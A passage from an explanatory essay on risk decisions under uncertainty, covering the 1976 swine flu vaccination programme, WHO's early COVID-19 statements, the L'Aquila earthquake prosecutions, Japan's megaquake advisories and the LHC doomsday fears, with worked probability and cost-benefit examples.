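In January 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an army training base in New Jersey, began to fall ill. The state's chief epidemiologist, Martin Goldfield, bet the senior army doctor that they had influenza, and the doctor sent samples to the state laboratory to settle it. Goldfield won the bet when some of the samples turned out to contain the common Victoria strain, but the laboratory couldn't identify the virus in others. In February, the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, identified that virus as swine flu, which normally infects pigs.

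Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) wrote *The Swine Flu Affair* as a report for a later health secretary, Joseph Califano, using official files and interviews with the people involved. They explain that CDC was worried because the virus had apparently passed from person to person and hardly anyone under 50 would have antibodies to it. Scientists also believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans.

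Gaydos, Top and colleagues (2006), in *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976*, describe 13 cases, all in soldiers aged 17 to 21, one of whom died. Army doctors estimated from blood tests that the virus had infected about 230 recruits, fewer than the 500 that officials had at first thought possible. One death in 230 infections is a fatality rate of about 0.4%, much lower than one in 13. Because this estimate rests on a single death, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.01% to 2.4% of those infected.

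To look for more cases, investigators tested 95 other patients at Fort Dix in February and collected samples from hospitals, doctors' offices and medical examiners around New Jersey. They isolated influenza virus from 188 people outside the base, and all of them had the Victoria strain. If even 2% of the influenza in the area had been swine flu, and these people were a fair sample, the chance of finding no swine flu among the 188 would have been only about 2%.

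### From "possible" to "will"

CDC's advisory committee on immunisation met on 10 March. Neustadt and Fineberg found that most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, although the influenza specialist Edwin Kilbourne thought one very likely. Nobody argued for a specific probability at the meeting. CDC's director, David Sencer, remembered one member summing up the case by saying that a pandemic had always followed the discovery of a new strain.

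That record consisted mainly of two new strains, in 1957 and 1968, and both caused pandemics. Laplace's rule of succession therefore gives a 75% chance that the next new strain will cause one too. But the record was biased, because doctors were much more likely to notice a new strain that caused a pandemic than one that infected a few hundred people and disappeared. Even the outbreak at Fort Dix was discovered partly because of a bet.

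Three days later, Sencer wrote a memo recommending that the government vaccinate the whole country, citing "a strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. On 15 March, the health secretary, David Mathews, asked what the probability was, and an official answered, "Unknown." Mathews took this to mean that the probability was above zero, which he thought was "enough for action if you know in time." That day he wrote to the budget director that there was evidence "there will be a major flu epidemic this coming fall" and that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans.

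Mathews was right that an unknown probability isn't zero, but he had no estimate to compare with a threshold for acting. Neustadt and Fineberg add that some committee members may have had separate probabilities in mind for the virus spreading and for it being as severe as in 1918. Multiplied together, two chances of 2% give 1 in 2,500, and two chances of 20% give 1 in 25. Mathews treated both the spread and the severity as certain in his note.

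Sencer and Millar (2006) later disputed part of this account in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*. They write that CDC deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic and that a member of Mathews's staff raised it with the White House. But Neustadt and Fineberg quote Sencer's own memo, in which he linked the virus to the 1918 pandemic in the second of his listed facts and gave its American death toll.

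On 24 March, President Ford met a group of scientists that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival inventors of the two polio vaccines. He asked for objections and heard none, though one expert later regretted not saying they should wait until the threat was real. Ford then announced that he would ask Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child", saying the country couldn't take a chance.

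### Two alarms about the vaccine

Vaccination did not begin until 1 October because of disputes over who would pay if the vaccine harmed anyone. By then, people were raising alarms about the vaccine as well as the virus.

On 11 October, three people over 70 died shortly after their injections at a clinic in Pittsburgh. The county stopped vaccinating and nine states followed. But Donald Millar, who ran the programme at CDC, estimated that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans aged 70 to 74 died each day, so about 11 of every 100,000 people vaccinated at that age would die within 24 hours by coincidence. Laboratory tests found nothing wrong with the vaccine, and most of the states soon resumed vaccinating.

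The second alarm came in November, when a doctor in Minnesota reported a vaccinated patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that causes paralysis and is occasionally fatal. CDC showed no interest in a single case, but several more turned up within about a week, and it surveyed neurologists in 11 states to compare vaccinated with unvaccinated people. The same kind of comparison had explained the Pittsburgh deaths, but this time it suggested a real excess of cases among the vaccinated. According to later figures, vaccinated people had about 11 times the normal risk of the syndrome, but that was still only about 1 in 105,000, and their risk of dying from it was about 1 in 2 million.

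Officials suspended the programme on 16 December. Neustadt and Fineberg count more than 40 million civilians vaccinated by then. Sencer and Millar give 45 million, and Kilbourne gives 43 million in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. The higher figures may include some people whom the armed forces and the Veterans Administration vaccinated separately. At the rates above, 40 million vaccinations would mean about 380 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome and 20 deaths. One human case of swine flu without a direct link to pigs had appeared that autumn, in Missouri, and there had been no epidemic.

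### The question nobody answered

Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticise officials for combining two decisions with different deadlines. The officials had to decide in March whether to make the vaccine, because manufacturers grew it in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters, but they could have decided later whether to inject it. Sencer's memo presented both as a single choice, "go or no go", and left the White House less than two weeks to make it.

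According to a reporter at the March committee meeting, Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked at what stage of the preparations and of the disease they would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead. Nobody answered. In April, he wrote to Sencer that they could still be cautious if no significant outbreaks had appeared by September. He thought they should go ahead if the virus returned.

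Alexander was proposing that people take the urgent step now and decide in advance what evidence will make them take the next one. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest a second outbreak of a specified size as the trigger. Without a trigger, Ford had no grounds for changing his mind over the summer. He had acted because a pandemic was possible, and in August, after six months without a case anywhere in the world, officials could still tell him that it was possible.

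Agreeing on the trigger early also protects officials from blame. John Seal, a senior federal health official, recalled that he or a colleague had warned Sencer what people would say if a pandemic came while the vaccine was still in the refrigerator. If the trigger had been published, Sencer could have defended stockpiling the vaccine as a plan everyone had accepted.

### What a stockpile would have cost and saved

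A simple decision tree shows what officials could have gained by waiting. Sencer's budget was $134 million, including $100 million for vaccine. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the pandemic would kill 50,000 Americans and that vaccinating 150 million people beforehand would save half of them. Waiting for a second outbreak to vaccinate them would save only 20,000, because some people would catch the virus before they were immune. The vaccine would kill 1 in 2 million recipients, or 75 people.

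- Make no vaccine
  - Pandemic: 50,000 deaths
  - No pandemic: no deaths and no cost
- Make the vaccine and give it to everyone in the autumn
  - Pandemic: 25,075 deaths and $134 million
  - No pandemic: 75 deaths and $134 million
- Make the vaccine and store it unless there is a second outbreak
  - Pandemic: 30,075 deaths and $134 million
  - No pandemic: no deaths and $100 million

If the chance of a pandemic was 10% in March, making the vaccine was clearly worthwhile, and using it in the autumn looked better than storing it. But six months of surveillance could weaken the case for using it. Suppose that if a pandemic was coming, doctors somewhere had a 90% chance of finding more cases by October. Finding none would reduce the odds of a pandemic from 1/9 to 1/90, which is a probability of about 1.1%.

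| Chance of a pandemic | Expected deaths with no vaccine | With vaccination in the autumn | With a stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (March) | 5,000 | 2,575 | 3,008 |
| 1.1% (October) | 549 | 350 | 330 |

By October, the stockpile would lead to slightly fewer deaths and would usually save the remaining $34 million as well. The two plans lead to the same number of deaths when the chance of a pandemic is about 1.5%. An adviser who put the chance at 20% in March would put it at 2.4% in October and should still favor vaccinating, while one who started at 2% would be at 0.2% and should favor waiting. The committee members' private estimates led to opposite decisions, so there was good reason to ask for them.

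The answer also depends on how quickly clinics could vaccinate people after a second outbreak. Sencer's staff argued that air travel would spread the virus across the country before the vaccine, which took two weeks to work, could protect anyone. Some leading sceptics told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and completed the vaccinations within two months. If waiting would save only 5,000 people instead of 20,000, the balance point falls to about 0.4%, and vaccinating in October is better even at 1.1%.

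Officials in October didn't know how dangerous the vaccine was, so they couldn't have done this exact calculation. But CDC's head of surveillance expected some neurological side effects, and Alexander had argued for waiting partly because he thought doctors should be conservative about injecting 200 million people.

Holding the vaccine in a stockpile would have prevented most of the about 380 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome and let the government use the vaccine later if needed, but the government would still have spent about $100 million on vaccine it turned out not to need. In February 1977, after Victoria flu broke out in a Miami nursing home, Califano released the stored doses that protected against both Victoria flu and swine flu for people at high risk, while the doses for swine flu alone stayed in storage.

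### Was the programme reasonable at the time?

Sencer and Millar argue that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact than underreact. They point out that influenza vaccines had a good safety record and that vaccination cost little compared with a pandemic. If swine flu had spread, the benefit of vaccination would have far outweighed the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome. In the decision tree, vaccinating everyone before a pandemic saves 25,000 people and kills 75.

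A danger with a 10% chance of happening usually doesn't happen, so the absence of a pandemic doesn't show that officials were wrong to prepare for one. This is a good defence of making the swine flu vaccine. Neustadt and Fineberg also thought that some positive response in March 1976 was inevitable.

This is a weaker defence of starting the injections in October. Kilbourne still defended immediate vaccination decades later, but Sencer and Millar concede that the decision to begin based on the Fort Dix outbreak deserves "serious question and debate". Overreacting when in doubt is also a poor general rule, because some overreactions, such as a nuclear launch after a false missile alarm, would themselves be catastrophes. Even in the swine flu case, Neustadt and Fineberg feared that people would accuse CDC of crying wolf the next time it urged a new preventive programme.

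### "No clear evidence" in January 2020

On 31 December 2019, health officials in the Chinese city of Wuhan reported a cluster of pneumonia cases. Over the next three weeks, WHO's public position on whether the cause could spread between people changed several times:

- On 10 January, WHO sent countries guidance on detecting and managing cases, and said the evidence suggested "no or limited human-to-human transmission", according to Medical Xpress (2020).
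- On 12 January, it reported "no clear evidence" of such transmission and no infections among health workers. The notice, WHO's *COVID-19* (2020), drew on information from China's National Health Commission about 41 confirmed cases.
- On 14 January, it told a press briefing that limited transmission was "certainly possible", according to WHO's own record. WHO's *Archived* timeline adds that any such transmission among the 41 cases had been mainly within families.
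- On 21 January, its Western Pacific office wrote that it was "now very clear" that there was at least some transmission, as Nation, a Kenyan newspaper, reported.

On 14 January, WHO also tweeted that preliminary investigations by the Chinese authorities had found "no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission". This left open the possibility that the virus was spreading between people, but many readers could easily miss that. Fox News' *WHO haunted by January tweet saying China found no human transmission* later described the tweet as a claim that there had been no human transmission. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction confirmed that the tweet was authentic but said people were sharing it with misleading context.

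Readers weren't entirely to blame for the misreading, because the tweet didn't mention that transmission between people was possible, although WHO's expert said so at a briefing the same day. WHO was also treating it as possible in practice. Its archived timeline shows that by 12 January it had advised health workers to take precautions against infection from patients, based on experience with the related diseases SARS and MERS. This was sensible, because masks and gloves are cheap enough to be worth using even if transmission is unlikely. WHO could have told the public that it didn't yet know whether the virus spread between people, and that hospitals should assume it did.

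On 22 January, WHO reported that evidence from China suggested person-to-person transmission. Its emergency committee couldn't agree on whether the outbreak was an international emergency and asked to reconsider within ten days, when it would have more information, according to Make Medicines Affordable's *22 January 2020*. A staged commitment requires both setting a date to reconsider and agreeing beforehand which findings would change the decision.

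### Looking and not looking

"No evidence" can mean that nobody has looked for something, or that people have looked and not found it. The difference matters because only a search that could have found the thing is evidence against it. Let s be the chance that a search would detect transmission if it were happening, and suppose the search never detects transmission that isn't there. When the search finds nothing:

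new odds = old odds × (1 − s)

If nobody has looked for evidence, the lack of it doesn't change the odds. Suppose there was a 50% chance at the start of January that the coronavirus spread between people. If it did, and the early investigation had a 30% chance of finding clear evidence, finding none would reduce the probability only to 41%. If a thorough search had a 95% chance of finding such evidence, finding none would reduce the probability to about 5%.

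Investigators in Wuhan had looked for person-to-person spread, but they had only 41 confirmed cases, and some of the possible evidence was ambiguous. If two relatives fell ill, one might have infected the other, or both might have caught the virus at the same market. The lack of reported infections among health workers would have been more informative, but only if hospitals were testing their staff and reporting the results honestly.

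The search around Fort Dix was much more thorough, and it was strong evidence that swine flu wasn't spreading in New Jersey that winter, but weaker evidence about the following winter. Some specialists feared that the virus was spreading without causing noticeable illness and would cause an outbreak in the next flu season. Walter Dowdle, who ran CDC's laboratory in 1976, writes in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* that more than a month after the Fort Dix outbreak, there was no evidence either that a pandemic would occur or that it wouldn't.

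### Li Wenliang and the cost of silencing rumours

On 3 January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for spreading "false rumours" about a new virus, according to the Lowy Institute's *Timeline of China's COVID-19 Response*. Suppressing rumours about disease may prevent some needless panic, but in this case Li's warning was true.

It isn't clear how much the reprimand delayed the response, because Wuhan's health officials had already reported the pneumonia cluster and a national inspection team had arrived in the city. But punishing someone for a warning can do more harm than ignoring the warning, because it discourages others from giving warnings. The same timeline records that on 14 January, national health officials warned of a major public health event in a closed conference call, while the public was hearing that there was no clear evidence of transmission.

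Punishment also makes silence less reassuring. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new disease is spreading in a city. If it is, there is an 80% chance that at least one doctor will speak up, and for simplicity suppose that doctors never raise false alarms. Hearing nothing should reduce the estimate from 10% to about 2%. If fear of the police lowers the chance of a warning to 20%, hearing nothing should reduce the estimate only to about 8%. Officials who forget that they have frightened doctors into silence will therefore estimate the risk at about a quarter of what it is.

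## The L'Aquila earthquake of 2009

In March 2009, Italian officials threatened to prosecute a man over his earthquake warnings. His warnings had no sound basis, unlike that of the doctor whom the Wuhan police reprimanded, but the officials denied a real danger while calming the people he had frightened. A week later, an earthquake killed 309 people (308 according to some sources) in and around L'Aquila, a city in central Italy.

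### The swarm and the radon predictions

An earthquake swarm is a series of tremors with no clear main shock. The swarm at L'Aquila began in October 2008, according to *Public understanding and scientific uncertainty* (Demichelis and Ongaro, 2024). The swarm grew stronger in January 2009, and some schools evacuated their pupils.

Gioacchino Giuliani, a technician at a nearby physics laboratory, thought he could predict earthquakes by measuring radon, a radioactive gas, with detectors he had built. The media reported his predictions widely, and some people left their towns. *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2011) lists at least two false alarms, on 17 February and 30 March. The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting for Civil Protection wrote the report at the Italian government's request after the disaster, and found no evidence that Giuliani had given the authorities a valid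 prediction of the earthquake.

On 29 March, he told officials to expect a strong earthquake within a week, probably centred on Sulmona, about 40 km from L'Aquila. The earthquake struck L'Aquila just over a week later, so anyone who had fled there from Sulmona would have been worse off. But the prediction was close enough that many Italians later believed the authorities had ignored a real warning.

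Scientists had good reason to reject Giuliani's use of radon to predict earthquakes. Radon levels do change around the time of earthquakes, but they change so often at other times that they produce too many false alarms to be useful for prediction. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, went further and announced that Giuliani would face prosecution for spreading alarm.

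### A meeting called to reassure

On 30 March, a tremor of about magnitude 4 shook the city, the strongest so far. Bertolaso summoned the Major Risks Commission, the government's scientific advisers on disasters, to meet in L'Aquila the next day. The news site Blitz Quotidiano reported that, in a phone call tapped by police, he told a regional official the meeting would silence "any imbecile" and calm people's worries. According to *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, 2013), he also said the experts would call a hundred magnitude-4 tremors better than silence, because they released energy and so prevented a damaging earthquake.

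This theory is wrong. Each one-point increase in magnitude multiplies the energy released by about 32, so a magnitude-6.3 earthquake releases about 2,800 times as much as a magnitude-4 one. A hundred magnitude-4 tremors would release less than 4% of that energy, and L'Aquila had had far fewer. Small tremors also tend to make a large earthquake more likely in the following days, because earthquakes cluster.

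Bertolaso's deputy Bernardo De Bernardinis, who was not a seismologist, repeated the theory to journalists. He said the scientific community had told him "there is no danger, because there is an ongoing discharge of energy".

Sources disagree about when De Bernardinis said this. Demichelis and Ongaro describe him reassuring television viewers after the meeting and telling them to go home and have a glass of wine. But Jordan places the "no danger" statement before the meeting, and the prosecutor at Italy's supreme court said De Bernardinis gave the interview just before it began. The earlier time is more credible, since it comes from the court proceedings. If he spoke then, he couldn't have been reporting its conclusions, because the commission hadn't met yet.

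The meeting was short, and nobody gave a probability. Grandori and Guagenti (2009), in *Prevedere i terremoti*, quote the minutes. Enzo Boschi, a seismologist, thought a shock like the one that devastated L'Aquila in 1703 was unlikely soon, but said it couldn't be ruled out absolutely. Giulio Selvaggi, another seismologist, said smaller shocks had preceded some recent earthquakes by days or weeks, but many swarms had ended without a strong earthquake. Franco Barberi, who chaired the discussion, concluded that there was no reason to consider a sequence of small shocks a precursor of a strong earthquake.

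Jordan and the international commission quote this conclusion with an extra word: no reason to consider the sequence a *sure* precursor. That version is correct, and Jordan defends it as accurate but incomplete. The minutes that Grandori and Guagenti quote leave out "sure". The statement then contradicts what Selvaggi had just said, and it ignores that something which precedes some earthquakes is still a sign, even if it often proves false.

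### The night of 5 April

Shortly before 11 p.m. on 5 April, a magnitude 3.9 tremor shook the city. People in this part of Italy have traditionally spent the night outdoors after such shocks, and some did so. Vincenzo Vittorini discussed whether to leave with his wife and their frightened nine-year-old daughter. He remembered officials saying that each shock reduced the chance of a large one, and persuaded them to stay in their flat. At 3:32 a.m. the main earthquake brought down the building, killing his wife, his daughter and five other people.

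### What the courts decided

Prosecutors brought manslaughter charges against De Bernardinis and six scientific experts who had attended the meeting. They called the defendants' risk assessment "generic and ineffective" and accused them of giving the public incomplete, imprecise and contradictory information. Scientific societies around the world protested that nobody can predict earthquakes, but the defendants were not charged with failing to predict one.

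In October 2012, the Tribunale di L'Aquila (2012) convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. In 2014, an appeal court acquitted the six experts and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. The supreme court upheld both decisions.

The appeal court found that the commission's message had not been reassuring enough to overcome the townspeople's alarm. The supreme court prosecutor asked the judges to uphold the acquittals but argued that the interview did have that effect, Blitz Quotidiano reported. The only conviction that survived was that of the man who had said there was "no danger". The courts therefore didn't punish anyone for failing to predict an earthquake, and the acquittals don't mean that his statement was reasonable.

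Jordan saw no merit in prosecuting people who had tried in good faith to protect the public. Like the reprimand in Wuhan, the first verdict could also have frightened experts into silence, because a court had convicted seven people for reassuring the public after officials had threatened another man with prosecution for alarming it.

### How much the danger had risen

Thomas Jordan, the American seismologist who chaired the international commission, estimates that the swarm had raised the chance of a large earthquake by perhaps a hundred times, but that the chance was still small. A week before the disaster, it was below about 1%, so an alarm would have been more than 100 times as likely to be false as staying silent was to miss a large earthquake.

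Other estimates of the increase vary widely. Gulia, Tormann and colleagues (2016), in *Short-term probabilistic earthquake risk assessment considering time-dependent b values*, used several methods to calculate the daily chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 or more near L'Aquila. Jordan gives the increase only as a multiple, so the table applies it to the 2016 paper's figure for normal times.

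| Estimate | Chance per day | Compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 0.002% (1 in 50,000) | 1 |
| Standard clustering models, just before the earthquake | 0.005% to 0.01% | 2.5 to 5 times |
| Jordan's rough multiple | 0.2% (1 in 500) | 100 times |
| Gulia and colleagues' new method, just before the earthquake | 0.45% (1 in 222) | 225 times |

The new method uses the relative numbers of small and large tremors. Normally, tremors become about ten times rarer with each step of one in magnitude, so about 1 in 100,000 tremors above magnitude 1.3 would exceed 6.3. In the last week before the earthquake, they became only about 4.6 times rarer with each step. If that pattern held up to magnitude 6.3, about 1 in 2,000 would exceed it, which is 50 times the normal proportion.

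Gulia and colleagues developed this estimate in hindsight, for a swarm they knew had ended in disaster. They say others should test the method on many past swarms, including those not followed by a large earthquake, before anyone relies on it. They also overstate the result in their conclusions, putting the increase at more than 1,000 times when their own percentages give 225 times.

Grandori and Guagenti used a longer record from Garfagnana, a seismic area in Tuscany. About 2 in 100 moderate shocks that might have been foreshocks there were followed by a strong earthquake. That was about 100 times the chance in an ordinary week, and they report similar results for two other Italian regions and southern California. Spread evenly over a week, 2% is about 0.3% a day, which is close to Jordan's estimate. Some of the gap between this figure and the standard models' estimates may come from different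 definitions of a strong earthquake, since earthquakes of magnitude 5.3 or more are about ten times as common as those of 6.3 or more.

All of these estimates give the swarm a likelihood ratio above 1, whether it is nearer 3 or 200. Giuliani's radon readings had no comparable record to support them. Officials were right that his method was unreliable and that no other method could tell them whether a large earthquake was coming, but neither point was a reason to dismiss the tremors as evidence of a higher risk. De Bernardinis went further and said that the tremors were discharging energy that would otherwise cause a large earthquake. If that were true, their likelihood ratio would be below 1, and every new shock should have made people feel safer.

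Jordan thinks that Giuliani's predictions drew the authorities into trying to answer a yes-or-no question, whether a larger earthquake would come. They couldn't answer it, but their reassurances sounded like a "no". The international commission uses the term "anti-alarm" for a definite statement that no earthquake will happen. Such a statement is also a prediction, and it lacks scientific support just as Giuliani's did. The officials could have said that a large earthquake was unlikely but much more likely than usual, and then talked about precautions.

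### Which precautions the swarm justified

Suppose the chance of a large earthquake was 0.2% a day, as Jordan's multiple implies. The earthquake killed 309 people and drove more than 65,000 from their homes, so a typical resident's chance of dying in it was roughly 0.5%. Gulia and colleagues considered evacuations costing $20, $50 and $500 per person per day, and valued a life at $1 million. At that value, a typical resident's expected loss if the earthquake comes is $5,000. If the chance of dying in a weak stone building is 5%, the expected loss there is $50,000.

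The action threshold is again the cost of a precaution divided by the loss it averts. The table assumes three precautions:

| Precaution | Cost per person per day | Share of loss averted | Threshold, typical building | Threshold, weak building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking exits and moving heavy objects away from beds | $0.50 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Sleeping outdoors or with relatives in a safer house | $20 | 50% | 0.8% | 0.08% |
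| Evacuating the city | $500 | 100% | 10% | 1% |

At a risk of 0.2% a day, everyone should check their exits and people in weak buildings should also sleep elsewhere, but the city should not evacuate. Evacuating would be worthwhile for a typical resident only if the danger were 50 times greater. *When are mitigation actions warranted* (van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi, 2010) also found, in a study of L'Aquila, that evacuation is rarely worth its cost. It recommended concentrating on the weakest buildings and those on the poorest soil. Gulia and colleagues, using a new method of their own, found that moving people out of the weakest buildings at $50 a day would have been worthwhile three days before the earthquake.

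The answers change with the assumptions. If the standard models were right and the chance was at most 0.01%, only checking exits in weak buildings would reach its threshold. If saving a life is worth $10 million, as in the tornado example, all the thresholds are ten times lower. At a 0.2% chance, it would then make sense for everyone to sleep elsewhere, and for people in weak buildings to leave even at a cost of $500 a day, but still not for the whole city to evacuate.

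Gordon Woo, who works for a risk-modelling firm, suggests a way to allow for such doubts in *Quantitative Protocols for Decision-Making in Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2017). He divides the expected benefit of a precaution by its cost and converts the ratio into a level of confidence that the benefit exceeds the cost. He assumes that both the probability of an earthquake and the ratio of loss to cost could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. In his example, someone in a weak building avoids an average loss of $50 a night by sleeping elsewhere, at a cost of $20. This ratio of 2.5 gives about 70% confidence, and a ratio above 10 would give 90%.

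Woo also points out that leaving home is worthwhile only for people who have somewhere cheap to stay. On the night of 5 April, the cost was small for many families because they were already awake and frightened. If a few more hours outside cost them $2 each instead of $20, the threshold for leaving a typical building falls from 0.8% to 0.08%, so a 0.2% chance is enough. Grandori and Guagenti make a similar argument about the whole city. The tremors had already disrupted daily life, so calmly explaining the increased risk and advising people where to gather and how to move hospital patients would have cost almost nothing extra, even if no earthquake followed.

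In Garfagnana in September 1920, a shock that everyone felt led many people to sleep outdoors. The next day, an earthquake of magnitude 6.4 destroyed more than 100 buildings but killed relatively few people. In January 1985, the authorities put the area on alert after a shock of magnitude 4.2, but no strong earthquake followed. That was the most likely outcome, since only about 2 in 100 such shocks precede a strong earthquake.

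### Publishing the probabilities

The international commission's remedy is operational earthquake forecasting. This means continually updating the probability of damaging earthquakes and publishing it officially. The commission made three main recommendations to prevent another L'Aquila:

- The authorities should publish probabilities all the time, not just in a crisis, so that people learn what a normal figure looks like.
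- They should decide in advance which precautions to take at which probability, based on costs and benefits.
- An independent panel of experts should assess the forecasts, and report to the head of Civil Protection.

Jordan stresses that scientists should estimate the danger, while officials weigh precautions against false alarms. Before the experts met in L'Aquila, officials had already decided to reassure the public. Under the commission's system, the experts might have announced that the chance of a large earthquake in the coming week had risen from about 1 in 7,000 to about 1 in 70, without having to say whether the city was safe. Vittorini could then have weighed that risk against the trouble of spending a night outside.

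Thresholds set in advance also make it harder for officials to decide first and find reasons afterwards. But their usefulness depends on how accurate the probabilities are. With a threshold of 0.08% for sleeping outdoors, officials using the standard models would have advised people in weak buildings to stay inside on 5 April, while officials using the new method would have advised them to leave. The commission therefore wants scientists to keep testing their models against earthquakes that happen after the forecasts.

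### Do such small probabilities help anyone?

Some seismologists doubt that preparedness should change with short-term forecasts. Gulia and colleagues cite an article by Wang and Rogers (2014) titled *Earthquake preparedness should not fluctuate on a daily or weekly basis*. The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting for Civil Protection conceded that nobody had convincingly shown that short-term forecasts add much to long-term ones, which guide building codes.

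Strengthening a weak building protects the people inside even from earthquakes that come without warning. Grandori and Guagenti estimate that about half of strong earthquakes have no foreshocks, so even perfect interpretation of swarms would not predict them. Seismologists already knew that L'Aquila was in one of the most dangerous parts of Italy. People can also tire of taking precautions during a long swarm. One in the Pollino area of southern Italy continued for more than a year without a destructive earthquake. At $20 a night, sleeping elsewhere for a year would cost each person $7,300, which might be better spent on strengthening the house.

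Cheap precautions may also be worth taking without a forecast. Suppose checking the exits once costs $3.50 of someone's time and the benefits last all year. Even at the normal risk of 0.002% a day, the check averts an expected loss of about $3.65 in a typical building and $36.50 in a weak one, so people in L'Aquila should have done it before the swarm started. But many people put such things off, and a swarm may finally prompt them to act.

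People may also have trouble using the numbers. Psychologists usually recommend stating risks as frequencies, such as 1 in 500, because this makes the base rate clear. Demichelis and Ongaro warn that this may backfire for rare disasters, because people tend to treat a probability as zero once it seems small enough. Saying that the risk is 100 times higher than normal may get more people to act, but partly because it hides how low the normal risk is. It seems more honest to give both the frequency and the increase, and to say what people can do, even if fewer respond.

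Buildings matter more than forecasts, as the critics say, but that isn't a good reason to withhold forecasts. After months of tremors, people will ask whether something worse is coming, and someone will answer them. Because officials gave no probabilities in L'Aquila, residents were left with Giuliani's predictions and De Bernardinis's reassurance.

### Japan's advisories

Japan has issued graded advice on a large scale. On 8 August 2024, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck off Kyushu, near the western end of the Nankai Trough, an undersea fault zone that has repeatedly produced earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more. The Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first "megaquake advisory" for the area. The agency put the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more there in the following week at roughly one in a few hundred, several times the normal chance.

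The government asked people to carry on with their lives while checking evacuation routes, securing furniture and making sure they had supplies. It didn't ask them to evacuate. A higher alert applies when part of the fault zone has already produced an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more. The authorities would then ask some coastal residents to leave for a week as a precaution, because they could not escape a tsunami in time.

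In December 2025, after an earthquake of magnitude 7.5 off northern Honshu, the agency issued a similar advisory for the coasts of Hokkaido and Sanriku, the first under a system that began in 2022. This time it put the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more within a week at about 1 in 100. It again asked people to stay at home but be ready to leave immediately. No earthquake of that size occurred within a week of either advisory, which was very likely given the stated probabilities.

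The advisory of August 2024 still disrupted the summer holidays. The government had not asked anyone to stay away, but some towns closed their beaches, hotels lost bookings, and the prime minister, Fumio Kishida, cancelled a trip to Central Asia. Suppose that a megaquake would kill 100,000 people, that the preparations would save 2% of them, and that the chance of one that week was 1 in 200. The advisory would then save ten lives on average, worth $100 million at $10 million each. If a million travellers cancelled and the country lost $200 on each trip, the cost would be $200 million, twice the benefit.

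## Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

Seismologists could compare the L'Aquila swarm with earlier ones, but people who feared that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) would destroy the Earth had no base rate to start from, because no particle accelerator had ever caused such a disaster. The LHC is a ring 27 km around, on the Franco-Swiss border near Geneva. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, uses it to collide two beams of protons at almost the speed of light. Its design energy is 14 teraelectronvolts (TeV), seven times that of its nearest rival when it opened in 2008. Critics warned that a collision might create something that would consume the Earth. Physicists replied that there was no danger, and hardly anyone outside their field could check either claim.

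### Black holes and strangelets

A black hole is a region where gravity is so strong that not even light can escape. In *The Black Hole Case*, law professor Johnson (2009) recounts that in 1999 physicists thought no accelerator in the foreseeable future could produce black holes. Two years later, theorists showed that the LHC might produce them if space has extra dimensions that make gravity much stronger at tiny distances.

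According to Stephen Hawking's theory, a black hole made in a collider would evaporate almost instantly. To destroy the Earth, it would have to be stable, move slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it, and swallow matter fast enough to consume the planet before the Sun burns it up.

The other main fear concerned strangelets, which are hypothetical lumps of matter containing "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds of quark found in ordinary atoms. The physicist Adrian Kent sets out what a disaster would require (*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, 2003):

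1. Strange matter is stable.
2. Some negatively charged strangelets are fairly stable too.
3. The collider can produce them.
4. A strangelet survives the collisions that slow it down in surrounding matter.
5. It then fuses with one nucleus after another, growing until it has consumed the Earth.

Kent says that physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against the first three convincing, but that the last two would be plausible if the first three were true. This fear first arose over the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven on Long Island, which began operating before the LHC.

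### Evidence from cosmic rays and dense stars

Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have already hit the Earth many times with more energy than the LHC can produce. KIT, a German research university, says it would take about a million LHC experiments to match the number of such collisions on Earth over several billion years.

But a cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so whatever it creates keeps moving very fast, whereas the LHC's beams meet head-on, so some of the products could be slow. A fast black hole with an electric charge would still stop inside the Earth, so the Earth's survival is good evidence that charged black holes are harmless. A fast neutral one could fly straight through, so the Earth's survival is little evidence that a slow neutral one would be harmless.

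Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, tried to close this gap. They thought stable, neutral black holes very implausible, but assumed for the sake of argument that they exist. How fast one would grow depends on the distance at which the extra dimensions stop affecting gravity. They considered two cases, measured in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre):

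- If the distance is less than about 200 ångströms, a black hole inside the Earth would grow too slowly to matter within the natural lifetime of the solar system.
- If it is more than that, a black hole could grow dangerously fast. But cosmic rays would also have created black holes in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast neutral ones. Those stars would have been gone long ago, yet astronomers see some that are at least a billion years old.

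The second argument works for any distance above about 15 ångströms, so the two cases overlap comfortably. Giddings and Mangano also assumed that black holes would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in the stars. They concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

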